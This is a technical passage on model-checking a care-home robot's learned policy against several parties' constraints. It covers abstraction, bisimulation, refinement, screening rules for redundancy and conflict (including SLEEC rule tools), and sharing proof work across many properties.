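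### Thirty-two states or 4,096

Predicate abstraction groups states by a few yes/no facts, called predicates. Suppose each party chooses three:

| Party | Predicates |
|---|---|
| Resident | The robot is in the bedroom; the camera is on; there is consent |
| Nurse | A call begins; the robot answers; the robot is on its way |
| Insurer | The robot is moving; a person is within reach; there is a collision |
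| Regulator | The resident can pay; a call begins; the robot answers |

Three predicates have 8 combinations, so four separate models with three predicates each need at most 4 × 8 = 32 abstract states in total. One shared model with all twelve predicates needs up to 2^12 = 4,096. The difference is larger for the regulator's check, which compares pairs of states. It covers up to 64 pairs in a separate model and up to 16.8 million in the shared one.

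These are upper limits. A collision requires a person within reach, so only 6 of the insurer's 8 combinations can occur. The nurse and the regulator also use two of the same phrases. If they mean the same thing by those phrases, the shared model has only ten different predicates, and its limit falls to 1,024.

### What merging does to the runs

The abstract model also needs steps. Let h(s) be the abstract state that contains the concrete state s. The usual rule, existential abstraction, puts a step between two abstract states if any of their members have one:

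a → b if there are states s and t with h(s) = a, h(t) = b and s → t

Every concrete run then has a matching abstract run. If all abstract runs satisfy a constraint written in the chosen predicates, so do all concrete runs. In *Model Checking and Abstraction*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994) derived such models from a program's text without building the full model first. One of the circuits they verified had more than 10^1300 reachable states.

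The abstract model may also have runs that the concrete system lacks, because it can join steps that start from different concrete states merged into the same abstract state. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a traffic light whose green and yellow states are merged into "go". The real light always returns to red, but the abstract one can stay on "go" forever. In the nurse's model, the robot can likewise stay "on its way" forever. To prove her 5-step deadline, the verifier needs more predicates to track how many steps away the robot is, although her constraint doesn't include distance.

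A verifier can use this abstraction to disprove a "some run" claim, but not to prove one. If no abstract run includes both finished laundry and a full battery, no concrete run does either. But an abstract run that includes both may not match any concrete run. The verifier can try to replay it on the concrete system, or build a different abstraction that has a step from a to b only if every concrete state in a has a step into b. Any run of that second abstraction that starts from a possible initial state matches a concrete one.

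The regulator's constraint covers every pair of runs, so a proof in the abstract model carries over to the detailed one. However, false alarms are likely. If an abstract state combines states where the robot answers next with states where it doesn't, the two copies can behave differently even though the robot is fair. The weaker constraint requires every run to have a matching run in which the resident cannot pay. A proof of this constraint in the abstract model may not carry over, because the matching run may exist only in that model.

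Existential abstraction discards probabilities. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps some of this information. It records lower and upper bounds on the probability of each action in each abstract state, and uses them to derive an upper bound on the probability of failure. That bound can be very loose. Suppose an abstract state merges safe positions with positions where the risk of a collision is 0.1% per step. If the robot is in a risky position for only 5 of the 1,000 steps, the true risk is about 0.5%, and the insurer should accept the policy. But an analysis that has to allow for a 0.1% risk at every step gives a bound of 63%.

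### Bisimulation

An abstraction has no false runs if it merges only states that behave alike. Two states are bisimilar if the same predicates hold in both and each can match every step of the other with a step to a bisimilar state. No observation in the chosen vocabulary, now or later, can then tell them apart. For Markov chains, Katoen, Kemna and colleagues, in *Bisimulation Minimisation Mostly Speeds Up Probabilistic Model Checking*, require bisimilar states s and t to have equal probabilities of moving into each class C of merged states:

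P(s, C) = P(t, C)

Under this condition, "every run" claims, "some run" claims and probabilities have the same answers in the small model as in the concrete one.

A program finds the classes by first grouping states that satisfy the same predicates. It then splits any class whose members have different probabilities of moving into some class. It stops when no class needs splitting, and the result has the fewest classes of any bisimulation for that vocabulary. According to *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022), virtually all known bisimulation algorithms work by repeated splitting.

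Adding a party can split these classes but never merge them. States in the same class of the new model agree on all the predicates, including the old ones, and have equal probabilities of moving into each new class. The new classes are therefore also a bisimulation for the old vocabulary. The old model already merged any two states that such a bisimulation can merge, so each new class lies inside an old one.

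The shared model may even need to distinguish states that no party needs to distinguish by itself. Suppose state s is equally likely to lead to a collision with the camera on or no collision with the camera off, while state t is equally likely to lead to a collision with the camera off or no collision with the camera on. Both states carry a 50% risk of collision, which matters to the insurer, and a 50% chance that the camera is on, which matters to the resident. If later events are also the same for each party, each can merge s and t in its own model. The shared model has to keep them separate because only s can lead to a collision with the camera on. None of the four constraints depends on that combination, but a joint probability limit might.

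Bisimulation can also split a single combination of predicates many times, so the limits of 8 and 4,096 do not apply to it. In the worst case, all 10,000 states stay separate. Clarke, Grumberg and Long found that exact abstractions usually allowed very little simplification. Katoen and colleagues had much better results with an anonymous-communication protocol whose members are largely interchangeable. They merged the largest version's 2,464,168 states into 221, and the total time fell from 20.6 to 4.2 seconds.

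Even a large reduction in states may not save time. Katoen and colleagues cite experiments by Fisler and Vardi on models without probabilities, where merging the states and checking the result took significantly longer than checking the original. Dehnert, Katoen and Parker point out that most algorithms also need the full set of reachable states before they can start merging. For the care home, merging is more likely to save time on the insurer's check, which takes 1,000 rounds, than on the resident's, which takes one pass.

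A model for one party can often merge more states than bisimulation allows. If only "every run" claims matter, *Generation of Reduced Models for Checking Fragments of CTL* (Dams, Grumberg and Gerth) gets better reductions by requiring only that each of two states can imitate the other, a weaker condition than bisimilarity. *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (2025) merges states that differ only in how many uneventful steps come before the next visible change. The resident could use such a model, but the nurse counts steps, so a shared model must preserve the number of steps.

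### Leaving out variables

If the world model describes states by variables, a verifier can remove some variables without listing any states. It starts with the variables in the constraint, adds every variable that can affect the next value of one already included, and repeats this until nothing new appears. These variables form the constraint's cone of influence, and the verifier drops the rest. All three kinds of claim carry over exactly, because the remaining variables behave the same whatever the others do. If the washing machine can be on or off in every situation but affects nothing that the resident's constraint depends on, leaving it out cuts the number of states from 10,000 to 5,000.

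A learned policy can make this method useless. If a neural network takes every sensor reading as input, any reading may affect any action, so the cone includes the whole model. The network's actions may not depend on the washing machine, but proving that requires comparing runs, as in the regulator's fairness check.

In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues tried to verify a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 one-bit memory elements. Removing irrelevant variables was not enough here either. They found a subtle error only when they also merged values of the relevant variables and added detail where it was needed.

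### Adding detail when a counterexample is false

Their method, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, starts with a coarse model and splits an abstract state only when a false counterexample makes it necessary. For the resident, it could work like this:

1. The verifier builds the 8-state model from the resident's predicates. The abstract state "outside the bedroom, camera on, no consent" contains states in the lounge and states in the corridor next to the bedroom.
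2. The robot starts in the lounge with its camera on. A robot filming in the corridor could be filming in the bedroom one step later, so the abstract model has a step to a forbidden state. The check fails.
3. The verifier replays the failing run on the concrete system. No lounge state has a step into the bedroom, so the counterexample is false.
4. The verifier splits the abstract state to separate the lounge from the corridor, and checks again.

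If the policy always turns the camera off before entering the corridor, the new model has no step from the lounge to a state in which the robot films in the corridor, so the false run disappears. The verifier has automatically derived the corridor condition that the earlier proof by induction needed. If the replay in step 3 had succeeded, the verifier would have found a real violation.

As with any existential abstraction, a proof of an "every run" claim carries over to the concrete system. The replay makes "some run" claims reliable too, but it does not recover probabilities. On a finite system, refinement always ends for constraints whose violations are single paths or loops, because each split adds a class and there are at most 10,000 classes. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues prove that finding the split that leaves the smallest model is NP-hard, so they use a faster method whose splits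 are good but not always the best. Three rounds were enough for the Fujitsu design.

These extra distinctions enlarge a shared model much more than separate ones. If each party needs one additional predicate, the separate models grow from 32 to at most 64 abstract states. The shared model's limit rises from 4,096 to 65,536, which is more than the number of concrete states, so the abstraction might save nothing. However, a finer model has fewer false runs, and a predicate added for one party may settle another party's check.

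### Abstractions of learned policies

To build an abstract model of the closed system, a verifier has to know which steps the policy makes possible from each abstract state. For a neural network, this means analyzing the policy over a whole region of inputs. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes work by Vinzent and colleagues, who applied predicate abstraction to such policies in planning problems. Their method outperformed predicate abstraction that ignored the policy and allowed every action. But it requires predicates supplied by the user, access to the network's internals, and a formal model of the environment.

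Errors also build up over time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) finds that the most mature tools check only a single decision. When a tool follows the policy through many steps, it usually computes a set that contains every state the system could have reached, along with some it could not, and this excess grows with the number of steps. This makes the insurer's 1,000 steps harder to verify than the nurse's 5. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the best algorithms produce either small abstractions slowly or large ones quickly. Learning the abstract model from data is an alternative.

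A verifier can shrink the network as well as the world model. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), a proof about the smaller network also holds for the original, but a counterexample may again be false.

*VESPA* (2026) uses failed checks to change the policy instead of the model. Once a violation has happened it is too late to recover, so the method traces the violation back to earlier states and adapts the policy there. Changing the policy gives all four parties a new closed system to check, whereas splitting a state in the resident's model leaves the other parties' results valid.

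### One model or four

The parties' models can differ, but each must allow every run of the same concrete system. Let R and A_i be as in the splitting rule, and let R_i be the set of runs that party i's model allows. If R ⊆ R_i and R_i ⊆ A_i for every party with a run-by-run constraint, then R ⊆ A_i for each of them, and the rule applies. In the earlier example, the model with the bedroom door always open left out the runs where somebody shuts the door, so R was not contained in R_i.

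If a tool derives all the models from one concrete model, it can guarantee R ⊆ R_i by construction. For each pair of abstract states, it must check whether some concrete state in the first has a step to some concrete state in the second. Four 8-state models have 4 × 64 = 256 such pairs, while a shared model has up to 16.8 million.

Separate models lose much of their advantage if four teams write them by hand, because somebody has to validate each one against the real care home, and new furniture in the lounge may require changes to several of them. A shared model needs to be validated only once, though a mistake in it can affect every party. It is probably best to validate one detailed model and have a tool derive a small abstraction from it for each party. Questions that involve several parties, such as whether a policy meets a joint probability limit, still require a model with all the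 relevant predicates.

### One word with two meanings

The nurse may count a call as answered when the robot reaches the resident, and the regulator may count it when the robot replies over the intercom. If the shared model has a single predicate "the robot answers" that covers both, a robot that says "coming" within 5 steps and never arrives satisfies the nurse's constraint. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the robot reaches the resident, which is what she asked for.

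The remedy is to define two predicates, "arrives" and "replies". If the nurse and the regulator still agree on what "a call begins" means, the shared model then has eleven different predicates and up to 2,048 abstract states, instead of 1,024. Separate models can each use one party's definition without adding states, but the sentence "the robot answers in time" in a summary for both parties would still mislead one of them.

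Using the broader meaning of a word for everyone is safe only where a proof would still cover what each party meant. A broader definition of "bedroom" makes the resident's constraint stricter, so the proof still holds for the resident's meaning, though a good policy may fail verification. A broader definition of "consent" weakens the same constraint, so a policy could pass and still violate what the resident meant. Some words have no agreed boundary even for one party. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of "harm", since people disagree about whether someone has been harmed in edge cases. The parties then have to choose a definition before the verifier can decide which states to merge.

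## Finding redundant, conflicting and vacuous constraints first

Once the parties have agreed on what their terms mean, a verifier can compare their constraints with one another before checking any against the policy. It may find that some constraints add nothing, or that no policy could satisfy them all.

### Four defects

Suppose a few more parties join the original four in the care home. A resident's daughter wants every call answered within 10 steps. The nurse's 5-step deadline subsumes this constraint, because every run that satisfies the nurse's constraint also satisfies the daughter's.

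A constraint is redundant if the others together imply it, even if no single one does. Suppose the night manager requires the robot to set out within 2 steps of every call, and the owner requires it to answer within 3 steps of setting out. The nurse's deadline is then redundant, because these two constraints together imply it, though neither does alone.

Constraints conflict if a situation can arise in which no action by the robot satisfies them all. Suppose the safety officer requires the camera to be on whenever the robot enters a room, and the robot can answer a bedroom call only by going in. If a resident who has not consented to filming rings from bed, the robot cannot satisfy the resident, the nurse and the safety officer at once. It could satisfy any two of them, by entering with the camera off, entering with it on, or staying outside.

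The last defect is vacuous satisfaction, where a constraint holds only because its trigger never occurs. For example, if someone forgets to connect the call button in the world model, no call ever begins, and the policy satisfies the nurse's constraint however slow the robot is.

Subsumption, redundancy and conflict do not depend on the policy, so the results stay valid when the manufacturer updates it. They may depend on the world model. For example, if the camera has no power in the laundry room, a ban on filming there is redundant. Vacuous satisfaction depends on the policy, so the verifier has to test for it again after every update. A policy that never enters the bedroom satisfies the resident's constraint vacuously, but the next version may enter it.

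### How to test for them

To check whether constraint φ implies constraint ψ, the verifier looks for a run that satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ. If no such run exists, φ implies ψ. The nurse's deadline implies the daughter's but not the reverse, so the verifier has to test each pair in both directions. To check whether ψ is redundant, it replaces φ with the conjunction of all the other constraints.

The verifier has to remove redundant constraints one at a time. If two parties submit the same constraint, each copy is redundant given the other, but deleting both loses the requirement. The verifier can test each constraint in turn against those that remain. One pass through the list is enough, because a constraint that was necessary alongside a longer list is still necessary alongside a shorter one.

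A conflict test must include a situation in which the constraints clash. A day with no calls satisfies the resident, the nurse and the safety officer, so their constraints become unsatisfiable only when the verifier adds the fact that a resident who has not consented rings from the bedroom. To find out whose constraints conflict, the verifier removes one constraint and tests again. If the conflict remains, it leaves that constraint out of the remaining tests, and otherwise it puts the constraint back. After trying each constraint once, it has a minimal conflicting subset, in which every member is necessary for the conflict. The full list may contain other conflicts.

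| Test | Checks for k constraints | k = 20 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsumption, every ordered pair | k(k − 1) | 380 | 39,800 |
| Conflict between two constraints, in one given situation | k(k − 1)/2 | 190 | 19,900 |
| Redundancy, each against the rest | k | 20 | 200 |
| Minimal subset for a known conflict | k | 20 | 200 |
| Trigger never occurs, for one policy | k | 20 | 200 |

The tests against the whole list are fewer, but each is a joint satisfiability question, which for temporal logic can be PSPACE-complete.

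Beer and co-authors introduced an automatic test for vacuity, and Kupferman and Vardi extended it to a wider range of temporal formulas. The verifier replaces one part of a formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and checks the policy again. If the harder formula still holds, the original part played no role in the result. In the nurse's formula, replacing everything after the arrow with "false" gives

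G(call → false)

which holds only if no call ever begins. Her formula contains six facts, one *call* and five *answers*, and replacing each in turn is enough to reveal whether any part is idle, because a larger idle part always contains an idle fact. But somebody has to interpret the results. Replacing the last *answer* with "false" shortens the deadline to 4 steps, and if the policy passes that check too, the robot may simply be faster than the nurse requires.

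The tests for subsumption and redundancy are designed for run-by-run constraints, but some implications between other constraints are obvious without them. For example, a 1% limit on collisions implies a 2% limit on the same collisions, and equal treatment at all times implies equal treatment at night.

### When screening pays

Let s be the cost of one implication test, c the cost of checking one constraint against the policy, d the number of constraints that screening lets the verifier skip, and N the number of policy versions it will check. Testing all ordered pairs pays if

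k(k − 1) · s < N · d · c

With twenty constraints that each have a 7-state monitor, an implication test searches at most 7 × 7 = 49 combinations of monitor states, because it doesn't involve the 10,000-state closed system. All 380 tests together search at most 18,620 combinations, while checking one constraint against the policy searches up to 70,000. Skipping a single constraint is therefore enough to justify the screening. Skipping one like the regulator's saves even more work, since it can avoid searching 100 million pairs.

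Full redundancy tests are less worthwhile here. Testing one constraint against the other nineteen may involve all twenty monitors, with up to 7^20 (about 8 × 10^16) combinations, while dropping a redundant constraint saves a check of only 70,000 combinations. A good solver may avoid most of the 7^20, but nobody can be sure of that in advance.

D³ (Discover Design-Space Dependencies), a 2018 algorithm, uses such implications to check many versions of one design. It first tests LTL constraints in pairs with an ordinary model checker, on a "universal model" that can produce every possible run. If all of these runs satisfy φ → ψ, the implication holds for any system. D³ stores the results in a table and, after each check on a design, looks up which other results follow. If the nurse's constraint passes, so does the daughter's, and if the daughter's fails, so does the nurse's. One version always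 checks the constraint with the most recorded dependencies next. D³ also skips whole designs when one setting makes another irrelevant. For example, a robot's volume setting is irrelevant when its speaker is off.

D³ also uses table entries where the failure of one constraint implies that the other holds, which is safe only if the system has a single run. With several runs, every run may satisfy one of the two constraints even though the policy satisfies neither, as with the choice between answering a call and paging staff.

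In a test on 1,620 designs for NASA's air traffic control system, with 191 constraints, D³ checked only 1,028 of the designs, with a median of 129 constraints each. It was 4 times as fast as checking every combination separately. In the stages where every constraint held, the speed-up ranged from 1.5 to 9.4 times, and these results do not rely on the unsafe inference. Finding the dependencies took about three hours, so D³ became faster only after about 120 designs. On seven designs for a Boeing wheel brake, with about 200 constraints each, finding the dependencies took about 50 minutes per design, much longer than checking the constraints directly.

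A single fixed policy is like one Boeing design. If the formulas are large and the model is easy to check, the parties would do better to skip the screening and check every constraint. If the manufacturer updates the policy often, each update is like a new design and the same table still applies, so the screening may eventually save more time than it takes.

### SLEEC rules

The savings from screening also depend on how many defects the constraints contain. Some of the best evidence comes from social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules, which lawyers, ethicists, doctors and others write in a restricted language close to English. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how these stakeholders choose principles such as autonomy, find something observable to stand for each,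 such as whether the user assents to a call for help, and write rules of the form "when *trigger* then *response* within *time*, unless *exception*".

Two rules for ALMI, a robot that assists people at home, can conflict. When the smoke alarm sounds, ALMI must call emergency support within 2 minutes. When it finds a person on the floor, it must call within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for 4 minutes. If the alarm sounds in the first 2 minutes of that ban, the whole period for the required call falls inside the ban. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to 1 minute, so that it always ends before the alarm call is due.

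Even "unless" needs an exact meaning. Some earlier work read "p unless q" as "p or q". *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) objects that a rule with two exceptions then has two possible, nonequivalent translations, p ∨ q ∨ r and (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r). If only q is true, the first is true and the second is false.

One SLEEC toolkit compares rules in pairs, which would miss the three-party conflict over the bedroom camera. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that tests the whole set together. It translates the rules into first-order logic, where each event is an object with a time. "Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request" means that for every request at time t there is an opening between t and t + 30. To test whether this rule is redundant, a solver looks for a case where all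 the other rules hold but a request is not followed by an opening within 30 minutes. If the solver finds this impossible, the rule is redundant. In one of the paper's examples, the robot must signal immediately after a request and open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal, which makes the 30-minute rule redundant. The rule is not redundant if the robot has 40 minutes after the signal instead of 20.

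To find conflicts, LEGOS-SLEEC first tests whether the rules allow a given trigger to occur at all. Feng and colleagues call it a "vacuous conflict" when they do not. This is a defect in the rule set and differs from vacuous satisfaction by a policy. The tool also looks for histories after which one rule blocks the response that another requires. Any conflict it finds this way is real, but it does not look for conflicts that arise without a directly blocked response, so finding none does not prove that the rules are free of conflict.

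Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine case studies with 233 rules in total. It found 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations, no vacuous conflicts, and eight redundancies, none of them intentional. The stakeholders, who were also co-authors of the paper, had already reviewed the rules by hand, so first drafts probably contain more defects. Still, if only about 3% of rules are redundant, skipping them saves little verification. Finding conflicts seems the better reason to screen, because a conflict can make it impossible for any policy to satisfy all the rules, and screening can reveal this before anyone builds one.

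LEGOS-SLEEC took between about 20 and 50 seconds per case study on a laptop. The largest set, with 39 rules, took 30 seconds, while a set of 29 took 46, so the number of rules was a poor guide to the time. A care provider with 500 rules could not predict its own time from these figures. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (Mohamed, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, but of individual queries rather than larger rule sets. The specialised solver inside LEGOS-SLEEC answered all 1,362 queries within 20 seconds each. A general-purpose SMT solver with a new encoding left 35 unanswered but was faster on the rest. Differences between the two solvers' answers also exposed errors in the SLEEC translation, one of which came from confusing two variables with the same name. Such an error could make a necessary rule look redundant, so parties should want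 an independent check before they drop any rule.

Two other studies timed people fixing problems in rules. In *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor worked on problems from four case studies (an assistive robot, a forest drone, a health monitor and a driver-attention system). All four people resolved problems faster with a new version of the tool that hides irrelevant details. However, each person used the old and new versions on different case studies, and the new version also had a better editor. On the assistive robot, the doctor was faster with the old version than either of the people using the new one. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025), two small groups repaired inconsistent rules. By hand, the groups fixed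 two of four rules within a 25-minute limit. With explanations from a language model, they fixed all four, taking 12.5 minutes for one case study and 25 for the other.

Rule sets may soon grow, because software has begun to write the rules. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) translates stakeholders' goals into SLEEC rules automatically, using up to four rules for each task the system performs. Fifty tasks could therefore produce 200 rules, with 39,800 ordered pairs. In a network of body sensors, the method found a conflict between a patient's new, narrower consent and a rule that required outdoor tracking to continue. Conflicts that such tests miss may still occur in operation. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) expresses conflicts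 between obligations as invariants in a model of the rules that runs alongside the system.

### Keep the constraint, skip the check

The daughter might object to deleting her redundant constraint. The nurse's 5-step deadline protects her mother today, but if the nurse later relaxes it to 15 steps, nothing in the list will limit the wait to 10 steps, and the daughter may not hear about the change.

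Feng and colleagues argue for deleting unnecessary redundancies because they can lead to inconsistencies later, when someone changes one rule and forgets its near-duplicate. Merging the two rules is often sensible when the list has a single owner. But neither the nurse nor the daughter has the authority to give up the other's requirement.

It is better to keep the daughter's constraint and record that the nurse's implies it. While neither changes, the verifier can skip the daughter's check, and the daughter can rely on the proofs of the nurse's constraint and the implication. If the nurse changes her deadline, the record shows that the verifier must test the implication again and, if it no longer holds, check the daughter's constraint directly. When several constraints together imply another, the record must list them all, since a change to any of them could break the implication.

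These records must not be circular. If the daughter and a son both ask for 10 steps, and the verifier records each constraint as implied by the other, it could skip both. Every chain of dependencies therefore has to end in constraints the verifier has checked against the policy.

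## Sharing work between constraints in one model-checking run

Even after screening, a verifier has to check most constraints against the policy, and separate checks repeat much of the same work.

Exploring the states is the easiest work to share. If the policy is a neural network, generating a step means running the network, which may take far longer than updating a monitor. Suppose one evaluation takes 10 milliseconds. A verifier that runs the network in every state of twenty separate products, each with a 7-state monitor, needs up to 1.4 million evaluations, or almost 4 hours. If it first runs the network once in each of the model's 10,000 states and stores the resulting steps in a table, the evaluations take 100 seconds, and all twenty searches can read the table. The insurer's and regulator's checks can use it too. The monitors stay in separate products, so their sizes do not multiply.

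Many systems have too many states for a table. Their verifiers can still share abstractions and facts about which states are reachable.

### Reusing facts from earlier proofs

Many hardware verifiers use IC3, an algorithm that proves a constraint by building an invariant. IC3 looks for a state that is one step from a violation and tries to show that the system cannot reach it. If it succeeds, it adds a clause (a condition made of simple facts joined by "or") that excludes the state and preferably many similar ones. Otherwise it works backwards through earlier states. It returns a counterexample if it reaches an initial state this way, or a proof once every step preserves the constraint and the clauses together. *Extended CTG Generalization and Dynamic Adjustment of Generalization Strategies in IC3* (2025) is an attempt to improve how IC3 generalises from one state to many.

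While proving the resident's constraint, IC3 might learn the clause "the robot is not in the corridor, or the camera is off". *Partial Quantifier Elimination And Property Generation* (2023) points out that once a proof succeeds, every clause that IC3 added is an invariant, meaning that it is true in every reachable state. Later proofs for other parties can therefore start from this clause. The visitor's constraint, that there is no filming in the corridor, needs no further proof because the clause already guarantees it.

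Goldberg and colleagues store the clauses in a file and reuse them in each later proof, which accounts for the large savings described earlier. The order of the proofs also matters. On two designs, their tool left some properties unsettled when it checked them in the order of the design file, but settled them all in a different order. Their rule of thumb is to start with the easy properties, so that the most clauses are available for the hard ones.

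Reuse is limited because IC3 derives only the clauses the current proof needs. *Partial Quantifier Elimination And Property Generation* notes that a constraint is often already close to being an invariant, so IC3 adds relatively few clauses. The clauses from a proof about cameras may therefore be no help in a proof about call bells.

### Grouping constraints that depend on the same variables

A verifier can also check several constraints in one run, but the model must then include everything that any of them depends on. Suppose two constraints each have 10 yes/no variables in their cone of influence, the set of variables that can affect them:

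| Variables in both cones | Variables in the joint model | States in the joint model, at most | States in two separate models, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 9 | 11 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| 8 | 12 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| 0 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,048 |

Joint checking saves work here only if the constraints have identical cones of influence. In a larger group, it can save work even if the cones differ a little, because one joint model replaces many separate ones. Adding a constraint with a different cone slows down the whole group, because the verifier must then check even the simplest constraint on the larger model.

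Cabodi and co-authors showed in experiments that good grouping can save a lot of work, but their method compares every pair of properties and needs the number of groups in advance. Dureja, Baumgartner and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Verification Scalability via Structural Grouping and Semantic Partitioning of Properties*, avoid both requirements:

1. The tool goes through the design once and gives each property a string of bits, one per variable, with a 1 for every variable in its cone.
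2. It puts properties with identical strings in one group.
3. It merges groups whose cones contain the same large blocks of mutually dependent variables, if those blocks make up at least 90% of the design's variables.
4. It merges groups whose strings are nearly the same, comparing them in pieces of 16 bits.
5. It checks the properties in each group together. Different groups can run in parallel.

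They define the affinity of two properties as

affinity = 1 − (variables in exactly one of the two cones) / (variables in the design)

In a design with 100 variables, two properties that use 10 variables each and share nine of them have an affinity of 0.98. The formula also counts as agreement any variable that neither property uses, so two properties with five variables each and none in common still score 0.90, though their joint model is small.

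The tool finds similar strings by hashing them instead of comparing every pair. For a design with 30,628 properties, grouping took 0.42 seconds, while a standard clustering method took 2.65 hours. The standard method found better groups, which reduced the checking time from 0.76 to 0.52 hours, but this saved less time than the grouping took.

Dureja and colleagues tested their method on 48 competition designs with 104 to 2,653 properties each. Grouping was up to 400 times faster than checking one property at a time, with a median of 4.3, and up to 72 times faster than checking all properties together, with a median of 3.5. To test whether similarity was responsible, they formed the same number of groups from properties with low affinity. On 24 designs, the high-affinity groups were always faster than the low-affinity groups, by a median factor of 2.5, and the low-affinity groups were often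 slower than checking each property alone.

Checking all the properties together was fastest on five of the 48 designs. One of these had 1,506 properties, which took 1.45 hours to check together, 4.76 hours in groups and 18.6 hours one by one. A single proof method could settle nearly all the properties in such designs, so repeating it for each of 192 groups wasted time.

Properties in the same group can still need different variables. The tool therefore builds one abstraction for the group, records which variables each property required, and splits the group if those variables differ too much. Splitting reduced the time on one design from 2.04 to 0.65 hours, but slowed the check slightly on some easy designs.

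For a learned policy that reads every sensor, the cones may again include the whole model. Grouping by cones would then put all the constraints that depend on the robot's actions in one group, even if they concern different behaviour. Splitting by abstraction could still separate these constraints.

Guha Roy and colleagues group properties by what their parts of the circuit compute, which might also help here. A neural network turns each part into a list of numbers, and the tool groups properties with similar lists. The groups may overlap, so a hard property can benefit from one group while it helps the members of another. Their verifier looks for violations within a growing number of steps, which usually doesn't prove that a property always holds. Across ten designs, grouping increased the search depth by an average of 14% to 430% per design, counting only the 680 of 955 properties that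 improved. The new groups had a higher maximum gain than groups from Dureja and co-authors' methods on eight designs, but a lower average gain on four. The 2026 method is therefore not clearly better than those of 2019 and 2020. Its test circuits come from competitions held in 2012 and 2013.

### Just-assume verification

Goldberg and colleagues call their method, in which each proof assumes all the other properties, "just-assume" verification. It has three steps:

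1. The verifier changes the closed system so that a run stops at the first state where any constraint fails.
2. For each party, it checks whether this shortened system can reach a state that violates the party's constraint.
3. If every check passes, all the constraints hold in the original system.

Soundness follows from the first-failure argument given earlier. Step 1 removes only transitions out of failing states, so the shortened system still contains any violating run up to its first failure. Checking a constraint that fails at that point finds the violation.

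The proof needs a first failure, so it works only for constraints whose violations happen at a definite step. Suppose one party wants the robot to eventually water the plants, and another wants it to eventually air the lounge. The robot does both on the same trip, but on one run it never makes the trip. That run violates both constraints, yet both would pass because each holds on every run where the other holds.

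Assuming a constraint with memory can enlarge the model. To assume the nurse's deadline, for example, the verifier must include her monitor in the model, and assuming twenty such constraints could bring back the full product. A proof that uses only some of the assumptions is still valid, so the verifier can leave out those that would enlarge the model too much.

Goldberg and colleagues call the constraints that fail their checks the debugging set. Each of them can be the first to fail on some run. Suppose the owner forbids the robot to set out with its battery below 20%, and a technician requires that the battery never run out away from the charger. If the policy starts some trips below 20%, and the battery runs out only on those trips, the debugging set contains just the owner's rule. The engineers know what to fix first, but the technician has no guarantee yet, because the technician's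 check shows only that this constraint cannot fail before another one does. If the owner decides to tolerate the violations, the verifier must stop assuming that the owner's rule holds and check the technician's constraint again. Goldberg and colleagues similarly never assume properties that the designers expect to fail.

Early failures are often much easier to find than late ones. In one example, a bug stops a counter from resetting, but the violation appears only after the counter reaches its limit. An ordinary IC3 check of the example's two properties took 113 seconds with a 16-bit counter and did not finish within an hour with a 20-bit counter. The just-assume check took 0.02 seconds for both sizes because it reported the other property, which can fail immediately.

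They found similar savings on competition designs with failing properties:

| Properties | Joint check | Just-assume check |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 10 fail, the rest open after 10 hours | 2 can fail first, 31 pass; 22 seconds |
| 61 | 26 fail, 35 hold; 260 seconds | 20 can fail first, 41 pass; 56 seconds |
| 80 | 30 fail, the rest open after 10 hours | 1 can fail first, 72 pass, 7 open; 2.4 hours |
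| 897 | 395 fail, the rest open after 10 hours | 3 can fail first, 894 pass; 550 seconds |

The two methods' results are not quite equivalent, because a "pass" in the last column does not rule out the property failing later. Much of the saving comes from the assumptions. For the design with 897 properties, separate checks without assumptions left 698 unsettled after 10 hours. But the assumptions made a noticeable difference on only two of eight designs where every property was true. They may help more when there are very many properties. Without assumptions, the slowest of the nine properties sampled from the design with 10,789 properties took 370 seconds instead of 7.7.

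Assumptions can also slow IC3 down. IC3 tries to generalise from one dangerous state to a large set, but the set can become very small if every state in it must satisfy hundreds of other properties. On a design with 630 properties, this requirement left 618 unsettled after 10 hours. When the tool ignored the assumptions during generalisation, it settled all of them in 1.9 hours. Ignoring the assumptions can produce false counterexamples, and when it does, the tool repeats the check with the requirement in place.

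### Adding and dropping constraints during the analysis

For software, it is often unclear at the start which properties will be hard to check together. In *On-the-Fly Decomposition of Specifications in Software Model Checking*, Apel, Beyer and colleagues (2016) therefore let the verifier change the set of properties while it runs. They checked 4,336 kernel modules against 14 rules for using Linux functions correctly, such as never acquiring the same lock twice in one process.

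The tool keeps the monitors separate from the program and records which rules it is tracking in each part of the state space. It can drop a rule without restarting. When it finds a violation, it reports the rule, drops it and continues, because the program may break other rules later on the same path. One strategy also drops a rule that has needed at least ten refinements of the abstraction and at least twice as many as any other rule, then later checks it alone for up to 15 minutes. Another strategy records which rules the module's code touches. It checks the seemingly irrelevant rules together, then checks any unsettled relevant rules one at a time. The most successful strategy combined the two.

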